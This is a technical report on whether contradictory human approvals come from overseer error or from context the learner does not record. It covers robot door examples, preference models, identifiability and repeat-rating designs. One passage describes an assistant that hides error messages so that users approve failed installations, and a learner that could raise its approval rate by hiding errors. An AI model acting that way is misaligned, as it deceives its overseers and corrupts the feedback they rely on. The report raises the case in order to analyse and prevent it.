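# Telling Overseer Noise from Missing Context in Contradictory Human Feedback

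## Contradictory approvals and the two ways to read them

Many AI systems learn partly from people's judgements of what they do. A person, called the overseer, approves, rejects or corrects the system's actions, or picks the better of two answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system towards what the overseer favoured. Developers train chatbots this way, and researchers have tried it on delivery robots and self-driving cars. The method runs into trouble when the feedback contradicts itself, with the overseer allowing something in one case and forbidding it in another that looks identical to the system. Perhaps the overseer made a mistake, and the learner should discount the odd answer. Or perhaps the cases differed in a way that mattered to the overseer but that the system never recorded. Then both answers were right, and discounting either one throws away information the system lacks.

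*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them. Its overseer knows this, so they approve when the robot proposes to open a push door on its own and refuse when the door is a pull door. The robot cannot tell the two types apart and records both as "closed door". If the building has as many pull doors as push doors, the overseer will approve about half of the robot's requests and refuse the rest without making any errors, but nothing in the robot's records will predict which requests are approved. A companion paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), reports figures for a variant in which the weight of the door matters. The overseer approves 50% of requests for "closed door", but once the robot records door size, the approval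 rate is 100% for light doors and 0% for heavy ones.

### What a learner does with an approval

A learner stores only the values of certain features of a situation. Those features make up its state representation, and each combination of values is a state. In the door example, the robot's representation has one relevant feature, whether the door is open or closed. A closed push door and a closed pull door are therefore look-alike cases, which are different situations that the learner records as the same state.

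The robot uses approvals to estimate how likely each kind of response is for each state and action. It then chooses among four levels of autonomy: leaving the action to a human, asking permission first, acting under supervision, or acting alone. It picks the level with the lowest expected cost, which includes the human's time. If the approval rate for "closed door" stays at one half, the robot has no good reason to act alone, even at push doors, where the overseer would always have allowed it.

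The robot's planning also goes wrong, though less obviously. In its model, a refusal leaves it in the same state, with the same chance of approval on the next request. At an approval rate of one half, it would therefore need an average of two requests per door. In the real building, a push door takes one request, while requests at a pull door are never approved. The robot still settles on the best level of autonomy available given such feedback, as Basich and colleagues point out, but that level may be low.

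Language-model developers usually train a reward model on human feedback to score actions or responses, then train the system to get high scores. When the feedback is a plain yes or no, the reward model can output a probability *p* of approval. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard loss for answers marked correct or incorrect, which also works for approvals. The penalty is −log *p* for each yes and −log(1 − *p*) for each no. If a state has 50 approvals and 50 refusals, the total penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.5, which fits the data perfectly but gives no useful information about doors.

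More often the feedback is a comparison between two options. The usual tool here is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain in *Distributional Preference Learning* that researchers commonly adopt this model to allow for noise or inconsistency in people's choices. Under this model, the 27% of choices that go to B are noise around a fixed pair of scores.

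In the door example, suppose the overseer compares "open it" with "wait for help", and opening scores 3 points higher at a push door and 3 points lower at a pull door. Under the formula, the overseer prefers opening about 95% of the time at push doors and 5% at pull doors. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rate is 50% and the fitted score difference is zero, which means indifference. If 70% of the doors are push doors, the pooled rate is 68% and the fitted difference is about 0.76, a mild preference for opening. This overseer has a strong preference at every door, but an overseer with that mild preference, in a building where all the doors were alike, would produce the same 68%.

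This merging of different situations is one form of what Whitehead and Ballard (1991) called perceptual aliasing. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, they studied robots that attend to only a few objects at a time, and found that the mapping between the world and the robot's internal states was many-to-many. One situation could produce several internal states, depending on where the robot was looking, and one internal state could stand for several situations. The second case causes contradictory approvals, so from here on "perceptual aliasing" means only that several world states map to one state in the learner's representation.

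Whitehead and Ballard's demonstration involves no human and no noise in the reward. A learner moves along a line of seven positions towards a goal worth 5,000 points, and the value of a position shrinks by a constant factor with each further step from the goal. With an illustrative factor of 0.9, the position two steps from the goal is worth 4,500 and the position five steps away about 3,280. Whitehead and Ballard made the learner record these two positions as one state. Its estimate for the shared state was between the two true values, too high for the distant position and too low for the near one. This blended value formed a false peak along the route. When the learner was allowed to adjust its behaviour to its estimates, it moved away from the best possible policy, even when it had started with that policy, and never settled on another. So averaging over cases that look alike can make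 a learner's behaviour worse as well as its estimates less accurate.

### Four sources of contradiction

The competing explanation is label noise, meaning recorded answers that differ from what the person really prefers. *CleanRM* (2026), a paper on training reward models from imperfect feedback, defines it in roughly this way and adds that the rate of noise varies from item to item. When one response breaks an explicit instruction, raters (anyone who supplies labels or preferences for training) have a clear preference. When one response is more practical and the other more empathetic, both can be reasonable and the feedback varies more. It is doubtful whether "noise" is the right word for that second case, since a rater who always favours empathy is not departing from their own preference.

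This report contrasts noise with hidden context, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the model trained on it. Their definition covers the date, the rater's identity and the rater's instructions. It also covers momentary errors of judgement, which they write as a random quantity added to each score. Such a broad definition is convenient mathematically, but someone deciding what to do about a contradiction needs finer distinctions. A log of half approvals and half refusals could come from slips, from overseers who differ, from a feature the learner does not record, or from something the overseer could not see, and each cause calls for a different response.

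An overseer makes a **slip** when they know the right answer but give the wrong one through tiredness or haste. Averaging several judgements reduces such errors, provided they are independent. If an overseer errs independently on 10% of judgements, the majority of three judgements is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five less than 1%. But some errors are not independent. In interviews reported in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), people who run labelling projects attribute good-faith errors to fatigue but also to shortcuts, such as judging the sentiment of a text by its keywords. A shortcut gives the same wrong answer every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise reports inconsistency that leans towards permissive judgements of harm, and averaging preserves that kind of bias.

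Slips are also a poor explanation for the door log, because the overseer would have to answer almost at random to produce an even split by slips alone. Basich and colleagues assume that the overseer is consistent up to some small error rate. If that assumption holds, a state whose record stays mixed is evidence of a gap in the representation.

**Stable differences between overseers.** Suppose two people supervise the robot on alternate days, one relaxed about doors and one strict. Each is consistent, but their pooled feedback looks erratic. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users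 benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant are much worse off.

Here the response is to model the person. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys methods for doing this, many of which predict a label from both the item and a learned description of the person labelling it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate reward function and tries to infer a new person's function from a few of their choices. Group membership is a weaker substitute. Xu and Jurgens find that demographic traits help explain labels on some tasks but do little on others. Even a perfect model of both supervisors would not determine whose rule the robot should follow at the door, so the people in charge of the robot have to decide.

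Approvals can seem contradictory because the learner does not record a feature that the overseer considers, as in the push-and-pull case. The response is to add that feature. Basich and colleagues describe a second example, in which a robot judges a pedestrian crossing only by the number of vehicles nearby, while its overseer also considers visibility, the time of day and the weather. In both examples, the robot may already have a sensor reading that would separate the approved cases from the refused ones, but not be using it. An algorithm can then search the unused readings for one that correlates with the approvals. Sometimes no such reading exists. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) mentions black ice on a pavement, which a person may know about and a robot's sensors may miss. The robot can still respect the person's refusal in such a case, even though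 it cannot explain it.

The overseer can also be the one missing context. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A user who sees the error rates the attempt poorly, while a user who sees no error may assume the installation succeeded and approve the same failure.

The better repair here is to show the overseer more. Adding a feature would be wrong and dangerous, because the feature that best separates the approvals from the rejections is whether the error was visible. A learner that records this feature will predict the user's verdicts very well and can raise its approval rate by hiding errors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) takes the approach of showing the overseer more for agents that work through long tasks. It tests whether a monitor can pick out consequential choices that the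 user was never told about and point to evidence the user can check.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often bad approvals come from missing information rather than plain slips. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants submitted 43 of 71 such programs with the defect still there. In 34 of the 43, they never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect, because they relied on the supplied checks, ran generic tests, or tested for the wrong problem. In five they had the evidence but misread it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Missing evidence was far more common than misread evidence, at least on these tasks. Asking participants how confident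 they were would not have helped much to identify the failures, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43.

The categories overlap a little in the same experiment. Participants could have read the defective code, so "lacked information" partly means "did not look". Whether they looked seems to have depended on what had just happened. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at best. If the difference holds up, some of what looks like random carelessness has a cause that a learner could record.

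*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that this sorting is necessary even with a noise model flexible enough to have separate parameters for each rater and each item. Such a model puts answers that carry no information about a person's values on the same scale of noisiness as answers that are informative only under one framing of the question, so it loses the difference between them. In the door example, extra noise parameters can record that answers about "closed door" are unreliable, but no setting of them will show which doors the robot should push.

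Labelling projects already suffer when managers mistake missing context for annotator error. Harvey and colleagues sort labelling problems into errors, ambiguous instructions, items that do not contain the answer, subjective judgements and the wrong kind of annotator, and they match remedies to each. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that managers often treat every low-agreement label as an error, reject the work and refuse to pay for it. If the instructions were unclear or the item did not contain the answer, new annotators will disagree in the same way.

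## What feedback data can and cannot identify

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 1,000 requests to open a closed door, each at a different door, with 500 approvals and 500 refusals. The overseer could have tossed a coin every time, or approved every request at a push door and refused every request at a pull door. When each door appears only once, no analysis of the answers can distinguish these two possibilities, even with a million doors.

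The reason is a basic fact about yes-or-no variables. Let $p$ be the probability that the overseer approves in one particular real situation, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p$ over all the situations that the robot records as "closed door". The answer at a randomly chosen door is yes with probability $\bar p$, however much $p$ varies from door to door. A mixture of yes-or-no variables is itself a yes-or-no variable, with a single parameter. Its variance has two parts:

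$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is occasion noise, the variation in one person's answers when everything relevant to the case stays fixed. $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ measures how much $p$ differs between the real situations. The total of 0.25 is all occasion noise for the coin-tosser and all difference between doors for the rule-follower. The log determines this total but not how it splits between the two terms. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) derives the matching result for raters. If *m* different raters each label an item once, the estimated share who prefer one answer has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/m$, where $p^*$ is the true share, whether each rater has a fixed view or wavers.

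Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The split between noise and hidden differences is not identifiable from single answers, but an assumption such as Basich and colleagues' small error rate can constrain it. If that rate is at most 5% at every door, occasion noise can contribute at most 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 of the total variance of 0.25, so at least 0.2025 must come from differences between doors. However, we cannot confirm the 5% from the log, because the coin-tosser violates the assumption and produces the same log.

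*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for economists who see only the overall share of people choosing each option. The people belong to hidden types, and the economists know only which options each type might choose. Barring rare coincidences, they can recover the share of each type exactly when each type can be paired with a different option that it might choose. This requires at least as many options as types. A "closed door" log could mix cases where the overseer always approves, always refuses, or answers at random. With three types and only two possible answers, nobody can recover the shares.

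### How much single answers leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly which explanations fit a given set of single answers. Their model describes raters who compare two options, but it applies equally well to approval (+1) and refusal (−1). Each rater has a stable hidden type $Z$, which covers anything lasting that affects their answers, such as their values or how they read the instructions. On a given question, a rater may favour +1, favour −1, or have no strict preference (0), which includes ties, declined answers, and options the rater cannot compare.

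For a rater of type $z$, let $a(z)$ be the probability of having no strict preference, and let $m(z)$ be the probability of favouring +1 minus the probability of favouring −1. Three averages over the population describe the question:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \operatorname{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)]$$

Saravanan and colleagues call μ the directional preference, τ the persistent disagreement and α the non-binary mass. τ is 0 when all raters have the same tendency, even if their answers fluctuate a lot. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the raters always favour +1 and the other half always favour −1.

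Most interfaces force people to pick a side. The model assumes that raters with no preference then pick by tossing a fair coin, so the overall probability of a +1 is (1 + μ)/2. Single answers therefore determine μ. They leave α and τ free to take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

A rater who has no preference some of the time can favor one side only the rest of the time, so $|m(z)| \le 1-a(z)$. Averaging this over raters gives the bound on α. Since $m(z)$ lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so the average of $m(Z)^2$ is at most 1 − α. Subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the bound on τ.

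Saravanan and colleagues also show that every point inside the bounds corresponds to some possible population. They do this by mixing a population of identical raters, for whom τ is 0, with a population of rigid ones who always say +1, always say −1 or never have a preference. If 70% of answers are approvals, μ is 0.4, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the answers could be coin tosses by people with no preference.

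At an even split the range is at its widest, and three extreme populations all fit:

| Population | One forced answer each | Same rater answers twice | "No preference" is an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that changes at random from moment to moment | Half +1 | Answers match half the time | Nobody chooses it |
| Nobody has a preference | Half +1 | Answers match half the time | Everyone chooses it |
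| Half always favour +1, half always favour −1 | Half +1 | Answers always match | Nobody chooses it |

So no test that uses only single answers can reliably tell such populations apart. Suppose a test classifies a set of answers as either "noise" or "persistent disagreement". The answers have the same distribution in every row, so if the test returns "noise" 80% of the time in the first row, it also does so 80% of the time in the third. It is then wrong 20% of the time in the first row and 80% of the time in the third. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so the larger is at least 50% at any sample size. For the same reason, if averaging the answers is right for one population and modelling each person separately is right for another, a developer who has only single answers cannot reliably choose between the two methods. Outside knowledge, such as a record of how careful the overseer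 is, can still help.

Real interfaces may be less informative than this model, because people with no preference may click "approve" as the default button rather than toss a fair coin. Saravanan and colleagues show that single answers then fail to identify even μ. Suppose half of all overseers have no view and click "approve", 20% favor the action and approve it, and 30% oppose it and refuse. Then 70% of the logged answers are approvals, although most overseers with a view oppose the action.

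### What a second answer adds

A repeat rating, meaning a second judgement of the same case by the same person, breaks the tie between noise and persistent disagreement. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be one rater's two answers, coded +1 or −1. The model assumes that the answers are independent once the rater's type is fixed. Each then has mean $m(z)$ and their product has mean $m(z)^2$. Averaging over raters gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] = \mu^2+\tau$, and therefore

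$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\tau$$

The identity can also be written in terms of disagreement rates, which require only counting. Two different raters disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$, while one rater asked twice gives different answers with probability $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$. The difference is $\tau/2$, and measuring it doesn't require knowing what the hidden types are or how many there are.

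Repeat ratings cannot detect missing preferences, as the table's top two rows show. Detecting them requires an interface that lets people abstain, and the share who do so gives α directly. Abstentions cannot distinguish a population of people who waver from one with two fixed camps, so a developer who wants all three quantities needs both repeat ratings and an abstain option. A single "no preference" button combines people who find the options equally good with people who cannot compare them, so separating those groups requires two buttons.

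Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule. If α is above a threshold, the developer should ask for richer feedback. Otherwise, the developer should personalise if τ is above a threshold, and treat the disagreement as noise if it is not. How much data this takes depends on Γ, the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. For the rule to be right on all |Q| questions with probability at least 1 − δ, these numbers per question are enough:

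$$n_{\text{repeat pairs}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6|Q|}{\delta}, \quad n_{\text{single}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6|Q|}{\delta}, \quad n_{\text{abstention}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6|Q|}{\delta}$$

For one question, with Γ = 0.13 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 9,100 repeat pairs, 36,000 single answers and 570 answers with abstention allowed. No labelling project would collect that much on one question. But the bounds come from a general inequality that holds for any bounded data, and they are much larger than most applications need.

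The paper's synthetic test uses far less data. It simulates 360 questions, 120 for each of the three responses, and gives the three groups the same values of μ so that single answers cannot distinguish them. Each question gets 512 single answers, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of answers with abstention allowed. With single answers alone, the test's rule always treats disagreement as noise, which is right for a third of the questions. With repeats added, the rule identifies the questions with persistent disagreement but misclassifies those where many raters have no preference. With abstention added instead, it identifies the no-preference questions but does not separate the other two groups. The rule reliably recovers all three groups only when it has both kinds of data. The simulated raters follow the model's assumptions exactly, so the test checks the estimators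 but provides no evidence about people.

Two answers per person are enough to estimate τ, but some goals need more. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank AI models by average utility, which depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1, 70% of users prefer model A by 0.3, and 30% prefer model B by 0.9. B has the higher average utility. Yet if noise means that users with a 0.3 preference pick their preferred model only 82% of the time, A wins about 58% of single comparisons, because the extra strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats a ranking method must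 be able to request, for each user and task, grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. This growth is slow, but public data falls short of even modest requirements. They note that one large release from the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all questions.

### Why a third option helps

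Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that even asking many different questions, once each, can completely fail to reveal the hidden types when each question has two options. In their analysis, each response has a list of features, such as length and formality, and each person has a list of weights β for how much they like each feature. A person's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

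Now suppose that half the population has weights β and the other half has the exact opposite, −β. If the first half prefers one response by a score difference of $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability for that difference, the overall probability of choosing it is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-x)=\tfrac12$$

A population divided evenly between people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones produces a 50–50 split on every possible pair of answers, as would a population that did not care about length.

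Offering three responses at once changes this. Suppose overseers who prefer long answers score a long, a medium and a short answer at 2, 0 and −2. Under the three-option version of Bradley-Terry, they choose the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. For overseers who prefer short answers, the figures are reversed. Overall, the long and short answers each get 44% of choices and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. The medium answer's low share reveals the two groups, although every pairwise comparison between these answers is a tie.

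Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics. With three or more options per question and unlimited people, one choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights under some conditions. The options' features must vary enough, the options a person sees must not depend on that person's type, and extreme weights must be rare enough. The theorem also assumes that the form of the noise is known.

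They tested the idea with three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated person make one choice. They then trained language models with an algorithm that groups people by their choices and fits one model per group. With three options, the best model for each of the opposite types predicted held-out preferences with 58% accuracy, up from 52% and 55% with two options. For the remaining type, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models given the true types and plenty of data reached 71–77%. The third option therefore helped with the opposite types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to these models remained.

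Three-way choices are a "necessity", as the subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper puts it, only when each person answers once or a few times. They also show that enough varied two-way comparisons from one person determine that person's weights, though the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features. Three-way choices reveal types but don't show whether the types are stable. If every person switched at random between loving long and short answers, the overall shares would still be 44%, 12% and 44%. Kops and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which a "type" can be a passing state of one decision-maker. Testing whether the camps are different people or the same people in different moods requires linking two answers from one person.

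### Crossing overseers with situations

The hidden variable in the robot's case is a property of the door, not of the rater as in the results of Saravanan and of Chidambaram. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) come closest to this case in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same input and give it one answer when it predicts the other. If having the first answer improves the prediction, the model must be grouping together inputs that have different answers.

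Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or it may be one of two coins with opposite biases that the model can't tell apart. If the coin is fair, seeing one toss doesn't help predict the next. If the two coins land heads 95% and 5% of the time, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 50% to 90.5%. They prove that, for a well-calibrated model, the covariance between the paired answers equals the variance of the true probabilities among the inputs that the model fails to distinguish. This variance is the $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ that single answers leave unknown.

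Two answers per input give only the variance. More answers help show the shape of the variation, such as whether a state contains two equally common types of door or one type with a rare exception. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) reports that, on a set of small images with at least 50 human labels each, estimates of label noise improved markedly when calibration used more than two labels per image.

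Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs by asking two random experts, so stable differences between experts count as noise. When overseers and situations both vary, a developer needs to separate their effects. The extension below is this report's own derivation and does not come from any of these papers.

Let $p(h,s)$ be the probability that overseer $h$ approves in situation $s$, where all the situations look alike to the learner. Draw overseers from a large pool and situations from the learner's usual work, independently of each other. The probability can then be written as

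$$p(h,s)=\bar p + A_h + B_s + C_{hs}$$

where $A_h$ is how lenient the overseer is in general, $B_s$ is how acceptable the action is in that situation to overseers on average, and $C_{hs}$ is whatever is specific to that overseer in that situation. Each term averages to zero and they are uncorrelated, so their variances $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_C$ add up to the total variance of $p(h,s)$.

Now take two answers, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If slips are independent, the answers covary only through the terms they share:

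| | Same situation | Different situations |
|---|---|---|
| **Same overseer** | $V_A+V_B+V_C$ | $V_A$ |
| **Different overseers** | $V_B$ | 0 |

The probability that two answers disagree is $2[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\operatorname{Cov}]$. Subtracting the disagreement rate in any other cell from the rate for different overseers in different situations therefore gives twice the variance in that other cell. Coding answers as ±1 makes variances four times as large, so Saravanan and colleagues have τ/2 where this formula has twice the variance.

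In the door example, suppose every overseer approves 95% of requests at push doors and 5% at pull doors, and half the doors are of each kind. If the same door is shown twice, the two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. Two look-alike doors chosen at random are equally likely to be of the same kind or of different kinds. The answers differ 9.5% of the time if the kinds match and 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time if they don't, which averages to 50%. The gap between 50% and 9.5% is 40.5 percentage points, or 0.405. This is twice the variance of the approval probability across doors, which is 0.45² = 0.2025 because the probability at every door is 0.45 above or below the average.

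Detecting a gap this large takes little data. Suppose a developer shows 20 doors twice each and concludes that there is a hidden difference if at most 5 doors get conflicting answers. An overseer who answers by coin toss would pass this test 2.1% of the time, and the overseer in the example would fail it 0.9% of the time. Detecting smaller gaps or rarer exceptions takes more repeats.

The other cells matter because several explanations fit the same low rate of self-contradiction. Each row below has a 50% approval rate, and the cells give the probability that two answers disagree. In every row except the first, each overseer follows a rule and makes a mistake 5% of the time.

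| Explanation | Same overseer, same door | Different overseers, same door | Same overseer, different doors | Different overseers, different doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone approves only push doors | 9.5% | 9.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Half the overseers approve every door, half refuse every door | 9.5% | 50% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Half the overseers approve only push doors, half only pull doors | 9.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

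A developer who only asked the same person twice about the same door could rule out coin tosses but could not tell the other three rows apart. If the developer only asked different people about the same door, the last row would look like pure noise, even though every overseer in it follows a rule. In that row, the robot needs to know both the kind of door and who is supervising.

None of these comparisons shows that the overseers are right. If an overseer mistakes one style of handle for a pull handle, they will refuse at those doors every time, and the refusals will count as persistent. Saravanan and colleagues give the same warning about τ, which may reflect real values or a nuisance such as different readings of the instructions. The data identify only whether an answer recurs. A recurring mistake has a cause that the learner could record, but the developer may not want the learner to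 copy the mistake.

### When a repeat is not really a repeat

The covariance identity assumes that only the stable causes link an overseer's first and second answers. This fails if the overseer recognises a repeated case and gives the same answer to be consistent, which makes noise look persistent. If they do this for a fraction $r$ of repeats and judge the rest afresh, their rate of self-contradiction is multiplied by $1 - r$. An overseer who answers by coin toss but remembers and repeats 81% of their answers will contradict themselves on 0.19 × 50% = 9.5% of repeats, the same rate as the careful overseer in the door example.

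Longer delays and unrelated cases in between should reduce the problem, and a later section covers results from studies in which people were asked twice. The crossed design offers another check, since a second overseer cannot remember the first one's answers. If everyone follows the push-door rule, two overseers at the same door still disagree only 9.5% of the time, while two coin-tossers disagree 50% of the time, whether or not they remember their own earlier answers. The check fails if the overseers confer, and it cannot detect a rule that only one overseer follows.

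Changes between the two showings cause the opposite error. If the hidden feature is the weather or the number of people in the corridor, it may change before the robot asks again, making a consistent overseer look inconsistent. If a quarter of the repeats in the door example effectively draw a new door type, the measured variance falls from 0.2025 to about 0.152, and self-contradiction rises from 9.5% to about 20%.

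A valid repeat has to restore what the overseer saw, either by returning to the actual door or by showing a full recording. The learner's own log is not enough, because the entry "closed door" omits the feature in question. If a developer shows the overseer only that entry and asks again, an overseer who pictures a different door each time will give conflicting answers half the time, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the original feedback was noise. Johnson and colleagues do not face this difficulty in their image experiments, because the repeated input is the whole image. Their model receives the relevant part but fails to use it, whereas the robot never received it.

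If the robot can return to the same door and recognise it, it could memorise the answer for that door. Repeat visits are still useful because they show whether the label "closed door" covers situations that differ in a way that will matter at new doors. Repeats are easier to arrange with stored chatbot conversations, but only the text stays the same. If a user made the original judgement in the middle of a task, showing them the same text a month later does not recreate the circumstances of that task.

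### Using sessions in place of repeats

Many logs contain no deliberate repeats but do contain runs of cases from the same day or place. If a hidden feature stays constant during a session while slips vary from one answer to the next, two answers from that session work like a repeat pair. Take the robot that judges road crossings by the number of vehicles nearby. If half the days are wet, and its overseer approves 95% of otherwise identical crossings on dry days and 5% on wet days, then two answers from the same day disagree 9.5% of the time, while two answers from different days disagree 50% of the time.

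The feature is usually only partly constant within a session. Suppose the robot works in one wing of a building each day, and 80% of the doors are push doors in one wing and 20% in the other. The approval rates in the two wings are then 77% and 23%, so the variance between sessions is 0.27² = 0.0729. Two answers from the same day disagree about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from different days. Comparing sessions therefore detects only 0.0729 of the 0.2025 variance that true repeats would reveal. In general, the covariance within sessions equals the variance of the session averages, which can never exceed the full variance between situations. If slips are independent, a positive covariance therefore gives a lower bound on the variance from hidden differences, but a covariance of zero may only mean that every session had the same mix of doors.

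The same approach works for raters. If a project records which labels came from the same person, it can look for correlations across different questions, even if nobody answered any question twice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can bring first-order improvements in training. Removing names and times from the log destroys the links between labels, but random codes for each overseer and each session would preserve them without revealing anyone's identity.

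However, slips within a session may not be independent. A tired or irritable overseer may refuse more often all afternoon, which produces the same correlation as a wing full of pull doors. If the cause is the building rather than one person's mood, the approval rates of two overseers on duty at the same time should rise and fall together, and a developer can check whether they do. With only one overseer, the developer can replay recordings of a few of Monday's cases on Thursday. The overseer will refuse again if the doors caused Monday's unusual refusals, but will answer as they do in Thursday's other cases if a bad mood caused them.

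## Noise models and the cost of applying them wrongly

Few labelling projects ask anyone the same question twice, so developers usually assume, rather than test, why answers contradict each other. They choose a noise model, which is a rule for how recorded answers differ from the right ones, and the training procedure handles every contradiction by that rule. The usual models assume that each case, as the learner records it, has one right answer or one score. This is false when the record leaves out something that mattered to the overseer.

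### Bradley-Terry randomness

The Bradley-Terry model treats choices that go against its scores as noise, and it gives everyone the same scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common extension, which adds a reliability parameter β for each rater:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A rater with a large β nearly always picks the option with the higher score, and a rater with β = 0 picks at random.

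This extension can make matters worse in the door example. Suppose one overseer works in a new building where every door is a push door, and another in an old building where half the doors are pull doors. Both approve 95% of requests at push doors and 5% at pull doors, so the first approves 95% of all requests and the second 50%. The model fits these figures perfectly if "open it" scores 2.94 points above "wait for help", with β = 1 for the first overseer and β = 0 for the second, which means the second overseer's answers count as random. The robot then learns to open every closed door, entirely from the overseer who never sees a pull door. Without the extra parameter, and with equal numbers of requests from each building, the pooled approval rate would be 72.5% and the fitted gap about 0.97, which leaves some doubt.

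The survey notes that using one β per rater is restrictive, because a person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. It cites work in which β varies with the type of prompt. This would limit the damage to cases involving closed doors but would not fix it, because the robot treats push and pull doors as the same type of case.

### Labels flipped at a fixed rate

A simpler model says that each case has a right answer and that the recorded answer is wrong with a fixed probability ε. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train on such data as if it were clean. Let ℓ(y) be the ordinary loss when the record says y, and let ȳ be the opposite answer. The corrected loss is

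$$\tilde\ell(y)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y)-\varepsilon\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the model predicts approval with probability 0.8 and ε is 10%. The ordinary loss is 0.223 for a recorded approval and 1.609 for a recorded refusal. The corrected losses are 0.050 and 1.783. If the right answer is approval, 90% of the records will be approvals and 10% will be refusals. The average corrected loss is then 0.9 × 0.050 + 0.1 × 1.783 = 0.223, which equals the ordinary loss on a clean label, so the errors cancel on average.

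*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, for *n* comparisons and *d* model parameters. Keeping this bound constant takes about 1.6 times as much data at ε = 10% as with clean labels, and 25 times as much at ε = 40%. At ε = 50%, the labels carry no information. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the method was more robust to noisy preferences than ordinary DPO.

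All of this depends on the right value of ε. If a fraction *q* of the records for some state are approvals, the corrected loss is smallest when the model predicts approval with probability

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

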